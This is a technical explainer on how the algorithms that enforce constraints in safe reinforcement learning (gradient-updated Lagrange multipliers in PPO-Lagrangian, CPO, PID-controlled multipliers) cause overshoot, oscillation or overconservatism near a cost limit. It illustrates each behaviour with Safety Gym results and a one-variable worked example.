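# How the choice of constraint-enforcement algorithm shapes model behavior near safety boundaries

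## What the constraint is and how behavior near it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts something people want to keep rare, such as collisions, excessive speed or harmful answers. Training then has to raise the reward while holding the cost under a limit. Several families of algorithms do this. Most put a weight on cost and adjust it during training, while some have no weight and switch between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost. Many of them reach the same solution in theory but behave differently in practice. One exceeds the limit before returning to it, another moves above and below it for most of training, and a third settles far below it and earns less reward than the limit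 allows.

### The constrained problem

A policy is the rule by which the system acts: for each situation, a probability for each possible action. In current work it is a neural network, and θ stands for the network's parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish. Add up the reward over an episode, average over many episodes, and the result is the expected return, J_R(θ). The same sum and average for cost give J_C(θ). The cost limit, d, is the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard formal frame for the problem, and it asks for the policy that solves

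maximize J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives two reasons to set a limit rather than subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty produces which level of safety. A penalty that is too small yields an unsafe system, and one that is too large may yield a system that learns nothing. Second, even a well-chosen fixed penalty guarantees nothing about behavior during training. The paper also addresses the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, because a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward. It answers that cost functions, like rewards, can come from human judgments, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" carries over from task to task better than a reward does. That seems right,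 but it doesn't resolve the main point of the objection, since a policy within its limit is safe only in the sense that the cost function captures.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common kinds of constraint. A limit on expected total cost is among the most popular, largely because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward. This limit restricts only the average across episodes, so it is much weaker than constraints that require the total to stay under the limit in every episode with probability 1, or the cost to stay under a threshold at every step. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it treats a few severe episodes and many mild ones as equal. In *Saute RL* (2022), one of the multiplier methods had a mean cost of 13.72 per episode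 while training on a simulated driving task, but a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 48 or more and a hundredth had a cost of 83 or more.

### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to handle the limit is to fold it into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Hold λ fixed for a moment. The term λd is then a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximizes J_R − λJ_C, and λ works as a price: a unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings in more than λ units of reward. Suppose a shortcut through a danger zone adds 3 to the reward and 4 to the cost. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut pays, since 3 − 2 is positive. At λ = 1 it does not.

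If the multiplier λ is too low, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy is more cautious than the limit requires. At a value in between, λ*, the best policy's cost is exactly d. (If the best policy without any limit already has a cost below d, λ* is zero.) *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) illustrates this with a curve of the highest return that any policy reaches at each level of cost. The slope of the curve is the extra return gained per unit of additional permitted cost, and where the curve is smooth, λ* is its slope at d. The steeper the slope there, the more return is lost by tightening the limit.

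λ* is unknown at the start, so the algorithm has to find it while the policy is still learning. Algorithms generally do this by maximizing L over θ and minimizing it over λ. When cost exceeds the limit, a higher λ makes L smaller, so λ rises. When cost is below the limit, λ falls toward zero. Methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier are called primal-dual methods, and most of them differ in their rule for updating λ. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ would need to change during training even if it started at λ*. Each round of training improves the policy only part of the way, so the pressure that reward puts on cost keeps changing, and so does the λ needed to keep cost within the limit.

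### How the policies learn

Many of the robot experiments train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates each action's advantage, A, which is how much better or worse things went than the policy's average in that situation. Training then shifts the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable. Shifting too far on one batch is risky because the estimates describe the old policy. PPO therefore takes the ratio q of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of min(qA, clip(q, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where "clip" limits q to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. Once q leaves this range in the direction that A favors, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. A common ε is 0.2. To add a constraint,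 one replaces A with A_R − λA_C, where A_R is the advantage in reward and A_C is the advantage in cost. The estimate of J_C used to update λ is noisy because it is an average over one batch. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per batch for their two simpler robots, or 30 episodes for each estimate.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, the prompt is the situation and the model's whole response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Training (often with PPO again) then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence between the current model and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are still meaningful.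 β is also a weight on an unwanted quantity, but it limits drift from the starting model and doesn't directly limit harm. Safe variants of RLHF add a cost model, a network trained on human safety judgments to score how harmful a response is, usually with zero as the boundary. If the limit applies to the average score, very safe responses with scores far below zero can offset harmful ones. Some methods limit the cost of every single response instead.

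### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The robot studies usually use OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019), a set of simulated environments, or its successor. Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate. Doggo has four legs and twelve joints. Each robot has three tasks: reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. The obstacles are hazards (circles on the ground that the robot can enter but should not), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random with every episode, so a robot cannot memorize a safe route.

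Each combination of robot and task has three difficulty levels. Level 0 has no dangers, level 1 has some, and level 2 has more. Levels 1 and 2 provide 18 constrained environments. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, whatever the source of danger, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its steps doing something unsafe.

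*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite because software it depended on was no longer maintained. It also added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), tasks that rely on camera images, tasks for several agents, and velocity tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Its experiments kept the cost limit at 25, as does much later work.

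The limit of 25 is a convention, and it is much stricter on some tasks than on others. Ji and colleagues report that plain PPO, with no constraint, incurs a cost of about 48 per episode when Point has to reach goals at level 1, about 399 when Car has to press buttons at level 1, and about 944 when the ant runs. Meeting the limit therefore requires cutting the cost by roughly half in the first case, but by about 94% and 97% in the other two.

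### Four behaviors and their measures

Overshoot is the amount by which cost exceeds its limit before the algorithm brings it back. The natural measure is the peak excess, the largest value of J_C − d over the training updates. An untrained policy may start above the limit for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, so the measurement should begin once cost first comes within the limit.

Oscillation means that cost swings slowly and repeatedly above and below the limit over many updates. One can measure it by summing the violation over training, where the violation at each update is J_C − d, or zero if that is negative. Stooke and colleagues use this sum as their main cost score.

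Chattering is rapid flipping between reward steps and cost steps close to the limit, and it occurs mainly in switching methods. The most revealing measure of it is the violation rate, defined here as the share of training updates at which cost exceeds the limit. Some papers count episodes instead, which gives a different number. Chattering produces a high violation rate but a small summed violation, because the policy crosses the limit constantly but never goes far past it.

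Overconservatism is the opposite failure, in which the policy stays further inside the limit than it has to and gives up reward or helpfulness. It can be detected by measuring the reward lost relative to the best policy within the limit, but not by any of the three measures so far.

Five invented runs of 100 updates each, all with a limit of 25, show how the measures come apart.

| Cost during the run | Peak excess | Violation rate | Summed violation | Average cost |
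|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0 | 0% | 0 | 25 |
| 45 for ten updates, then 25 | 20 | 10% | 200 | 27 |
| Ten updates at 35, ten at 15, repeated | 10 | 50% | 500 | 25 |
| 25.5 and 24.5 in alternation | 0.5 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 10 throughout | 0 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

The last column is close to the cost rate, which Ray and colleagues recommend as the safety score for a whole training run. It is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. They prefer it to a sum of violations because they count every unsafe contact as a harm, even one that falls under the limit. The cost rate is a reasonable count of harm, but it is nearly useless for describing behavior near the limit because, as they concede, it cannot distinguish a steady run from one that swings wildly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)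 follows the better practice of reporting violation rate, size of violation and average cost side by side.

Two of these measures need care. With noisy estimates, a policy that sits exactly on the limit will appear to exceed it about half the time, so a violation rate near 50% is not by itself evidence of chattering. The size of the excesses and the kind of step the algorithm was taking also matter. Reward lost is harder to measure because the best policy within the limit is unknown in any realistic task, so usually one can only compare methods with each other. On the level 1 goal-reaching task with the Doggo robot, Ji and colleagues recorded a return of 2.0 at zero cost for PPO with a multiplier, and a return of 12.7 at a cost of 12.4 for constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that computes each policy update under the constraint. Both costs are well within the limit of 25, so PPO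 with a multiplier gave up at least 10.7 of return. Caution may not be the reason, though, since a robot that never learned to walk safely would produce the same return and cost.

Averages over tasks can also hide violations on individual tasks. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms kept average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks. For the multiplier version of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, the mean over the six single-agent tasks is within the limit, at about 24.4, but the cost on the running humanoid task was 59.85.

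### During training and afterwards

A policy can violate the constraint during training or after it is finished, and which matters more depends on where training takes place. A robot that learns on a real factory floor can cause damage during training, and for that case Stooke and colleagues formulate the problem so that the limit must hold at every update, not just the last. In a simulator, or when a company trains a language model before release, a bad intermediate policy mostly wastes computing time, so the finished policy matters more.

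Constraint violations during training and in the final policy can differ in either direction. An algorithm may far exceed the limit early on and still finish within it, while one that oscillates may finish above or below it, depending on when training stops. Reported "final" figures often obscure this because researchers average over the end of training to reduce noise; Spoor and colleagues, for example, use the last 5%. If the oscillations are short compared with that window, the average can be at the limit while the last iterate, the policy that would be deployed, is well above it. Figures measured during training also aren't directly comparable with figures from separate tests of saved policies. *Saute RL* uses separate tests for most of its comparisons, but it uses training data for its comparison with the method of Stooke and colleagues, as they had done.

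### A small problem to compare the algorithms on

Real training runs differ in task, noise and tuning all at once, which makes it hard to see what the algorithm itself contributes. A problem with one variable removes all of that:

minimize ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, starting from x = 0.

Here x stands for the policy and also for its cost, the limit is d = 1, and the reward is −½(x − 3)². Left alone, x would go to 3, where reward is highest and cost is three times the limit. Since this is a minimization, the multiplier term enters with a plus sign:

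L(x, λ) = ½(x − 3)² + λ(x − 1).

For a given λ, L is smallest where its derivative, x − 3 + λ, is zero, so x = 3 − λ. Setting λ = 0 gives x = 3, which violates the limit, so the constraint must bind. That means x = 1 and λ = 3 − 1 = 2. As a check, substituting λ = 2 into L gives ½(x − 1)² + 2, which is smallest at x = 1, where its value, 2, equals ½(1 − 3)².

Here too, the multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable value improves as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers that value from 2 to 1.805, an improvement of 0.195, which is close to 2 × 0.1. If the multiplier is held at the wrong value, x settles in the wrong place. At λ = 1.5 it settles at 1.5, over the limit, and at λ = 3 it settles at 0, one unit inside. All four measures also apply here. Peak excess is the largest value of x − 1, the violation rate is the share of steps with x above 1, and the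 summed violation is the total of the excesses. Reward lost, for an x inside the limit, is ½(x − 3)² − 2, which is 2.5 at the starting point.

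## Gradient updates of a Lagrange multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with gradient updates of the Lagrange multiplier λ. It is the simplest primal-dual method for neural-network policies and a common baseline in robot studies. Its typical fault is oscillation, in which the policy exceeds the constraint limit, moves too far back inside it, and then exceeds it again. The rule for updating λ causes this oscillation, and the small problem is enough to show how.

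### One training update

Once a batch of episodes has supplied an estimate of J_C, the new multiplier is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. This is a gradient step, since the derivative of L with respect to λ is d − J_C and training minimizes L over λ. The maximum with zero matters because a negative λ would reward the policy for incurring cost. PPO then trains the policy on the combined advantage

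A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the combination a weighted average, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on avoiding cost, so the policy's gradient doesn't grow with λ. At λ = 2, for example, cost has two thirds of the weight. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ.

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of SafePO, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, has an example with a cost limit of 25, a measured cost of 50, an initial λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. The plain formula gives 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876, which would put 47% of the weight on cost after one update.

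SafePO instead updates λ with Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step these two quantities cancel, so the step equals the learning rate, 0.035, and λ becomes 0.036. Cost then has 3.5% of the weight, instead of the 47% it would have under the plain formula. The first step would be the same size whether the measured cost were 26 or 500. If the excess stayed at 25, λ would need 25 updates to reach 0.876. A ten-million-step run with Ray and colleagues' batches of 30,000 has only about 333 updates.

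OmniSafe (2023), a similar library, has the same ambiguity. The comment on its multiplier update states the plain formula, but the code passes the gradient to whichever optimizer the user names and then clamps λ at zero. A reported learning rate for λ therefore means little without the optimizer. The libraries also update λ at different times. In its example, SafePO updates λ before it combines the advantages, whereas OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* puts the multiplier update after all the rounds of policy training, so each policy update uses a λ that doesn't yet reflect the latest batch.

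### Why the multiplier lags behind the cost

Without the clamp at zero, the multiplier after k updates is λ₀ + α × (the sum of all k values of J_C − d). Control engineers call this integral control because the controller's output depends only on the accumulated error.

The update keeps raising λ while cost stays above the limit, so λ can't settle until the violation is gone. If training converges, the final policy satisfies the constraint, even when the advantage estimates are somewhat wrong.

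The drawback is that λ keeps rising as long as cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling fast. λ therefore peaks when cost gets back to the limit, so the pressure against cost is strongest just when no further reduction is needed. Cost then falls below the limit, and λ comes down only while cost stays there. Stooke and colleagues show this in a run where the Doggo robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind, a lag characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

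An excessive λ can also make a model overconservative. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with the density of each layer (the share of the layer in use) limited to 30%. Gradient updates of the multipliers left the layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, and training accuracy was 92.0%. A controller that also responded to the current violation kept every layer close to the limit and reached 95.1%. On a fairness task in the same paper, though, gradient updates reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%, as low as the controller did.

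Adding momentum to the updates of λ makes the oscillation worse. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary positive momentum is equivalent to integral control plus a term with the wrong sign, which makes λ rise faster while the violation is shrinking and more slowly while it is growing. They also tested Adam on a small classification problem with a known λ*. Even with the best settings from a grid search, the multipliers oscillated and never converged.

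This is directly relevant to SafePO. Suppose cost is 25 over the limit for 25 updates, then falls to the limit and stays there. Under the plain formula, λ would stop rising immediately. Adam, with its usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, would raise λ by about another 0.35, the equivalent of ten more full steps. Adam's small first steps may make the early response smoother, but they also make it slower, and momentum delays the change in direction.

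### Platt and Barr's equation

The physics of this oscillation predates deep reinforcement learning by decades. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks that minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. They let the variables and the multiplier change continuously, which is a good approximation to many small updates. With a learning rate α on the multiplier, as Stooke and colleagues write it, the two rules are

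x′ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ′ = αg(x),

where a prime marks a rate of change over training time. Differentiate the first rule and substitute the second, and λ′ disappears:

x″ + Ax′ + αg(x)∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation describes a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls x toward the constraint and gets stiffer as α grows. The damping matrix A represents the friction and consists of second derivatives, so damping comes entirely from the curvature of the objective and the constraint.

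Platt and Barr's convergence proof tracks the total energy of this system, which is the kinetic energy ½|x′|² plus the spring energy ½αg². This total changes at the rate −x′ᵀAx′. If A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the rate is negative whenever x is moving. The system then loses energy until it comes to rest on the constraint, as long as x and λ stay bounded. The proof does not limit how many times the system oscillates before it comes to rest.

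### The small problem in continuous time

In the small problem, f is ½(x − 3)² and g is x − 1, so the rules become x′ = 3 − x − λ and λ′ = α(x − 1), with λ never below zero. Both variables start at 0.

At first nothing restrains x. While x is below 1 the rule would push λ downward, but λ is already at zero and stays there. So x rises as if there were no limit and reaches 1 at time 0.41 with a speed of 3 − 1 = 2. The multiplier starts to respond only then. Write y for the excess, x − 1. From the crossing onward,

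y″ + y′ + αy = 0, with y = 0 and y′ = 2 at the start.

The damping is 1, the second derivative of f, for any α. If α is at most 0.25, the excess rises once and then decays without crossing the limit again, but if α is larger, the excess oscillates.

| α | Peak excess | First dip below the limit | Highest λ (λ* = 2) | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.78 | none | 2 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | none | 2 | 8 |
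| 1 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 2.33 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 2.89 | 0.9 |

Total violation here is the excess integrated over continuous time. In the two runs without oscillation, it equals exactly 2/α, because λ has to rise from 0 to 2 and, under integral control, only accumulated violation can raise it.

A higher α lowers both the peak and the total violation, but it also pushes x further below the limit, which reduces reward. At α = 4, the multiplier overshoots to 2.89 and drives x down to 0.68, where the reward is 0.68 lower than at the best allowed x. At α = 1, the corresponding loss is 0.37. Raising α above 0.25 also doesn't make the swings fade sooner. Their size shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2) for every α in that range, so a larger α only fits more swings into the same time.

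Real updates are discrete, which limits how large α can be. If both variables take steps of length h at the same time, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − h + αh²). When α is above 1/h, this factor exceeds 1 and the swings grow. A larger α also passes more of the noise in the cost estimate into λ.

### Without curvature the cycle never ends

Now replace the objective with a linear one: minimize −2x subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is still x = 1 with λ* = 2, and x still arrives at the limit with a speed of 2. But neither the objective nor the constraint has any curvature, so A is zero and the equation for the excess is

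y″ + αy = 0.

The system now has no damping. At α = 1 the solution is y = 2 sin t and λ = 2 − 2 cos t, where t is the time since the crossing. So x swings between −1 and 3 forever, and λ swings between 0 and 4, a quarter of a cycle behind x. Changing α changes only the size and speed of the swings. At α = 4, the swings in x are half as large and twice as frequent, but they still don't shrink over time.

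Discrete steps can make this steady cycle grow. If x and λ update at the same time, the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + αh²) at each step, but they stay bounded if the two update in turn, with the second using the new value of the first. Sohrabi and colleagues cite this difference as one reason to prefer alternating updates.

Platt and Barr's basic method produced "undamped oscillations" when they used it to recover a permutation matrix (one "on" entry in every row and column) from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, but one of the constraints was nonlinear. They damped the oscillations by adding a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², to the objective, and any c between 0.02 and 2 worked. In the linear example, the penalty adds a friction term, cy′, to the equation without changing the solution. PID control of the multiplier supplies similar damping without changing the objective.

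It is hard to say how much friction a reinforcement-learning problem has. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the share of time that a policy spends on each action in each situation, so a CMDP written in terms of those shares has no curvature, like the linear example. A neural network's parameters affect those shares nonlinearly, so A isn't zero for a real policy. But A isn't guaranteed to be positive definite either, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

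### What the convergence theorems promise

Two kinds of theorem support Lagrangian methods, and both are easy to over-read.

The first concerns the duality gap. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over all policies is at least as high as the best return within the limit, because a policy that obeys the limit loses nothing from the term −λ(J_C − d). Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that return, and the duality gap is the distance between the lowest of these bounds and the return itself. If the gap were positive, no value of λ would lead to the right answer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero as long as rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly inside the limit. This is far from obvious because the problem isn't convex in the policy.

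Their proof uses the linearity just described. If the shares of time of two policies are mixed in any proportion, some third policy produces exactly that mixture and earns the same mixture of the two returns and the two costs. The curve of best return against permitted cost therefore never dips below the straight line joining any two of its points. This means that at each point, some straight line touches the curve and never falls below it. The slope of that line is the multiplier λ*. For policies limited to what a network can represent, the loss is at most proportional to the network's approximation error. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use don't meet the theorem's condition, because they output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance.

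Their paper also bounds the number of multiplier updates needed to get near the optimal value. This result assumes that a learning algorithm maximizes L to within a fixed error between updates, whereas PPO-Lagrangian only improves the policy a little each time. And the quantity that converges is the bound on return, so its convergence doesn't show whether the current policy satisfies the limit. In the linear example, the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, λ = 2, is −2x + 2(x − 1) = −2 for every x, so x = 1 and x = 3 give the same value. Knowing λ* is therefore not enough to find the policy, and the gradient updates cycle forever even though the duality gap is zero.

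The other kind of theorem relies on timescale separation, meaning that the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy. Spoor and colleagues trace the idea to work by Vivek Borkar in 2005. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives a typical version. Both learning rates must shrink toward zero, with infinite sums but finite sums of squares, and the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's must also go to zero. With further conditions on noise and stability, training then converges with probability 1 to a fixed point. That point satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the cost does, but it may not be the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

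Slowing the multiplier removes the oscillation because the policy has time to settle for each value of λ, but it increases the violation. At α = 0.05 in the table, the peak excess is 1.78, close to the 2 that x would reach with no constraint, and the total violation is 40. As α approaches zero, the peak approaches 2 and the total grows without bound. Stooke and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, too, a slow multiplier allows many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

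The conditions also describe practice poorly. Learning rates of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy, where k is the number of updates, would satisfy Tessler and colleagues' conditions. But the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's would take 316 updates to fall to a tenth of its starting value, which is nearly the length of a full run in Ray and colleagues' experiments. SafePO's example keeps the multiplier's rate constant at 0.035, and no constant rate meets the conditions.

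### The 2019 comparison with CPO

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) (Achiam et al., 2017) looked like the better choice in theory for training where every intermediate policy matters. At each update, CPO approximates reward and cost near the current policy, then computes the step that most improves reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. A line search shortens the step if necessary. A bound on how much return and cost can differ between two nearby policies supports a guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraint. CPO also has a multiplier, but it calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update.

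Ray and colleagues compared it with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, with three random seeds per task. The figures below are averages over all the tasks at the end of training. Each column is scaled so that unconstrained PPO equals 1, and a violation of 0 means that cost was within the limit.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
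| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" and noted that the result overturned an earlier one. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors on tasks they infer were harder than those in its original tests. Integral control may explain why similar errors did less damage to the Lagrangian methods. CPO can underestimate the cost of its steps at every update, whereas in a Lagrangian method the resulting violations accumulate and raise λ until cost comes down.

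The Lagrangian methods' safety came with low returns, especially on the Doggo robot, where PPO-Lagrangian had a normalized return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. CPO reached 0.552 on Doggo but violated the constraint more than unconstrained PPO did. Ray and colleagues conclude that none of these methods learned to walk safely, so here too the low returns may not reflect caution. The ranking of the methods may depend on implementation. Ray and colleagues tuned each method by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments had used. In the later Safety-Gymnasium results, CPO was well within the limit on a Doggo task.

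### Adapting the policy's learning rate

A changing λ also complicates the policy update, because the same learning rate produces a different effective step when cost has a weight of 5 than when it has a weight of 1. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated car under a cost limit of 10. They held λ fixed and trained PPO-Lagrangian five times at each setting. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the car over the limit, but at λ = 5 the lower rate worked better.

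Chen and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the policy's learning rate as λ grows. If the reward's gradient changes at a rate of at most L_R as the parameters move, and the cost's gradient at a rate of at most L_C, then the Lagrangian's gradient changes at a rate of at most L_R + λL_C. One version of the method sets the policy's learning rate to 1/(2(L_R + λL_C)), and another makes it inversely proportional to the square of L_R + λL_C. These choices minimize two upper bounds on how far each policy update falls short of the best response to the current λ. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which they acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning.

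The adaptive rates matched or beat constant ones and made training more stable on four simulated tasks, with PPO-Lagrangian and one other algorithm. The practical version also uses PID gains for the multiplier, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of adaptive rates on the plain gradient rule.

The common practice of dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ already provided part of the remedy. With plain gradient steps, it has the same effect as the first version with L_R equal to L_C. It prevents oversized policy steps, but it doesn't address the multiplier's lag and can make oscillation more likely. In the small problem, dividing x′ by 1 + λ slows x by a factor of three near λ* = 2 without slowing λ, so the value of α at which oscillation begins drops from 1/4 to 1/12.

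## PID control of the multiplier

A gradient-updated multiplier lags because it responds only to accumulated violation. Industrial controllers usually combine three signals: the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). This is called PID control, and Stooke and colleagues applied it to the Lagrange multiplier in 2020. Their method changes how λ responds to cost but doesn't change PPO itself, so it adds almost no computation.

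### The three terms

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current violation (negative when the cost is below the limit), I is the running total of violations, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last batch. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed numbers that set the strength of each term. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the plain gradient update with learning rate K_I.

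Suppose the limit is 25, the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, and cost has just risen from 15 to 20. Over five updates the terms might look like this:

| Cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| 35 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 28 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 24 | −0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.07 |

Here λ peaks together with cost. The integral term by itself peaks one update later, when cost is already falling. It is still needed because, when cost is steady at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and only the integral term can hold λ at λ*.

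The derivative term counts only increases in cost, and decreases are clipped to zero. Without clipping, the fall from 35 to 28 would contribute −0.7 and push λ to zero while cost was still 3 over the limit. Stooke and colleagues wanted the term to resist increases in cost without hindering decreases. The term can also make λ positive while cost is still under the limit, if cost rises fast enough.

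Keeping I at or above zero prevents what control engineers call windup. If cost stayed 10 below the limit for 100 updates, an unrestricted total would reach −1,000, and a later violation of 10 would have to last another 100 updates before the integral term became positive. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) instead handles windup with a controller for inequality constraints whose internal total decays back to zero whenever the multiplier is at zero.

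### Where the extra damping comes from

The effect of the proportional term shows up in Platt and Barr's equation. Write α, β and γ for the continuous-time versions of K_I, K_P and K_D. With integral and proportional terms, the multiplier changes at the rate

λ′ = αg + βg′, where g′ = ∇gᵀx′.

Differentiating x′ = −∇f − λ∇g gives x″ = −Ax′ − λ′∇g, with A the damping matrix from before. Substituting for λ′ gives

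x″ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)x′ + αg∇g = 0.

The new term, β∇g∇gᵀ, acts as extra damping. For motion in a direction v, its contribution is β(∇g·v)², which is never negative. It slows only motion that changes the cost, so the policy can still move along the limit to increase reward. The damping also works without any curvature. The linear example that cycled forever now obeys y″ + βy′ + αy = 0, and its oscillations die out for any positive β.

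Platt and Barr's quadratic penalty adds the same friction, but it also adds a term cg∇²g, which can have either sign, and it changes the objective that the policy optimizes. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that for equality constraints, with suitable starting values, a proportional-integral (PI) multiplier produces exactly the same sequence of policies as gradient steps on the Lagrangian plus that penalty. For inequality constraints the paths differ, but under a mild condition the two methods are stable at the same solutions. This gives PI control a local convergence guarantee it had lacked.

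The guarantee doesn't apply to PPO, though, because the equivalence requires one policy step per multiplier update, and Stooke and colleagues took eight gradient steps on each batch. From the second step on, the policy follows the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed λ.

### The small problem again

In the small problem, x again reaches the limit at time 0.41 with speed 2, because a PI multiplier stays at zero until then. With α = β = 1, the excess y = x − 1 afterwards obeys

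y″ + 2y′ + y = 0,

whose solution is y = 2te^(−t), with t counted from the crossing. The excess peaks at t = 1, where it is 2/e, or about 0.74, against 1.09 under integral control. It then decays without ever going below the limit. The multiplier is 2 − 2e^(−t), so it rises smoothly to λ* = 2 and never passes it.

The derivative term adds mass rather than friction. While cost is rising, the full equation is

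(1 + γ)y″ + (1 + β)y′ + αy = 0.

The added mass makes x harder to accelerate, so x reaches the limit at a speed of 2/(1 + γ) instead of 2. But because friction is unchanged, the added mass also makes oscillation more likely, and the condition for avoiding it becomes (1 + β)² ≥ 4α(1 + γ). Clipping removes the added mass while x is decreasing.

| α, β, γ | Peak excess | First dip below the limit | Highest λ | Total violation |
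|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 2.33 | 2.4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.74 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, ½ | 0.68 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 0 | 0.36 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 0.37 | none | 2.05 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that, as under plain integral control, the total can't fall below 2/α, so changing β or γ at a fixed α lowers only the peak. Friction lowers the total indirectly by permitting a larger α without oscillation. With β = 3, α can be 4 instead of 0.25, and the total falls from 8 to 0.5.

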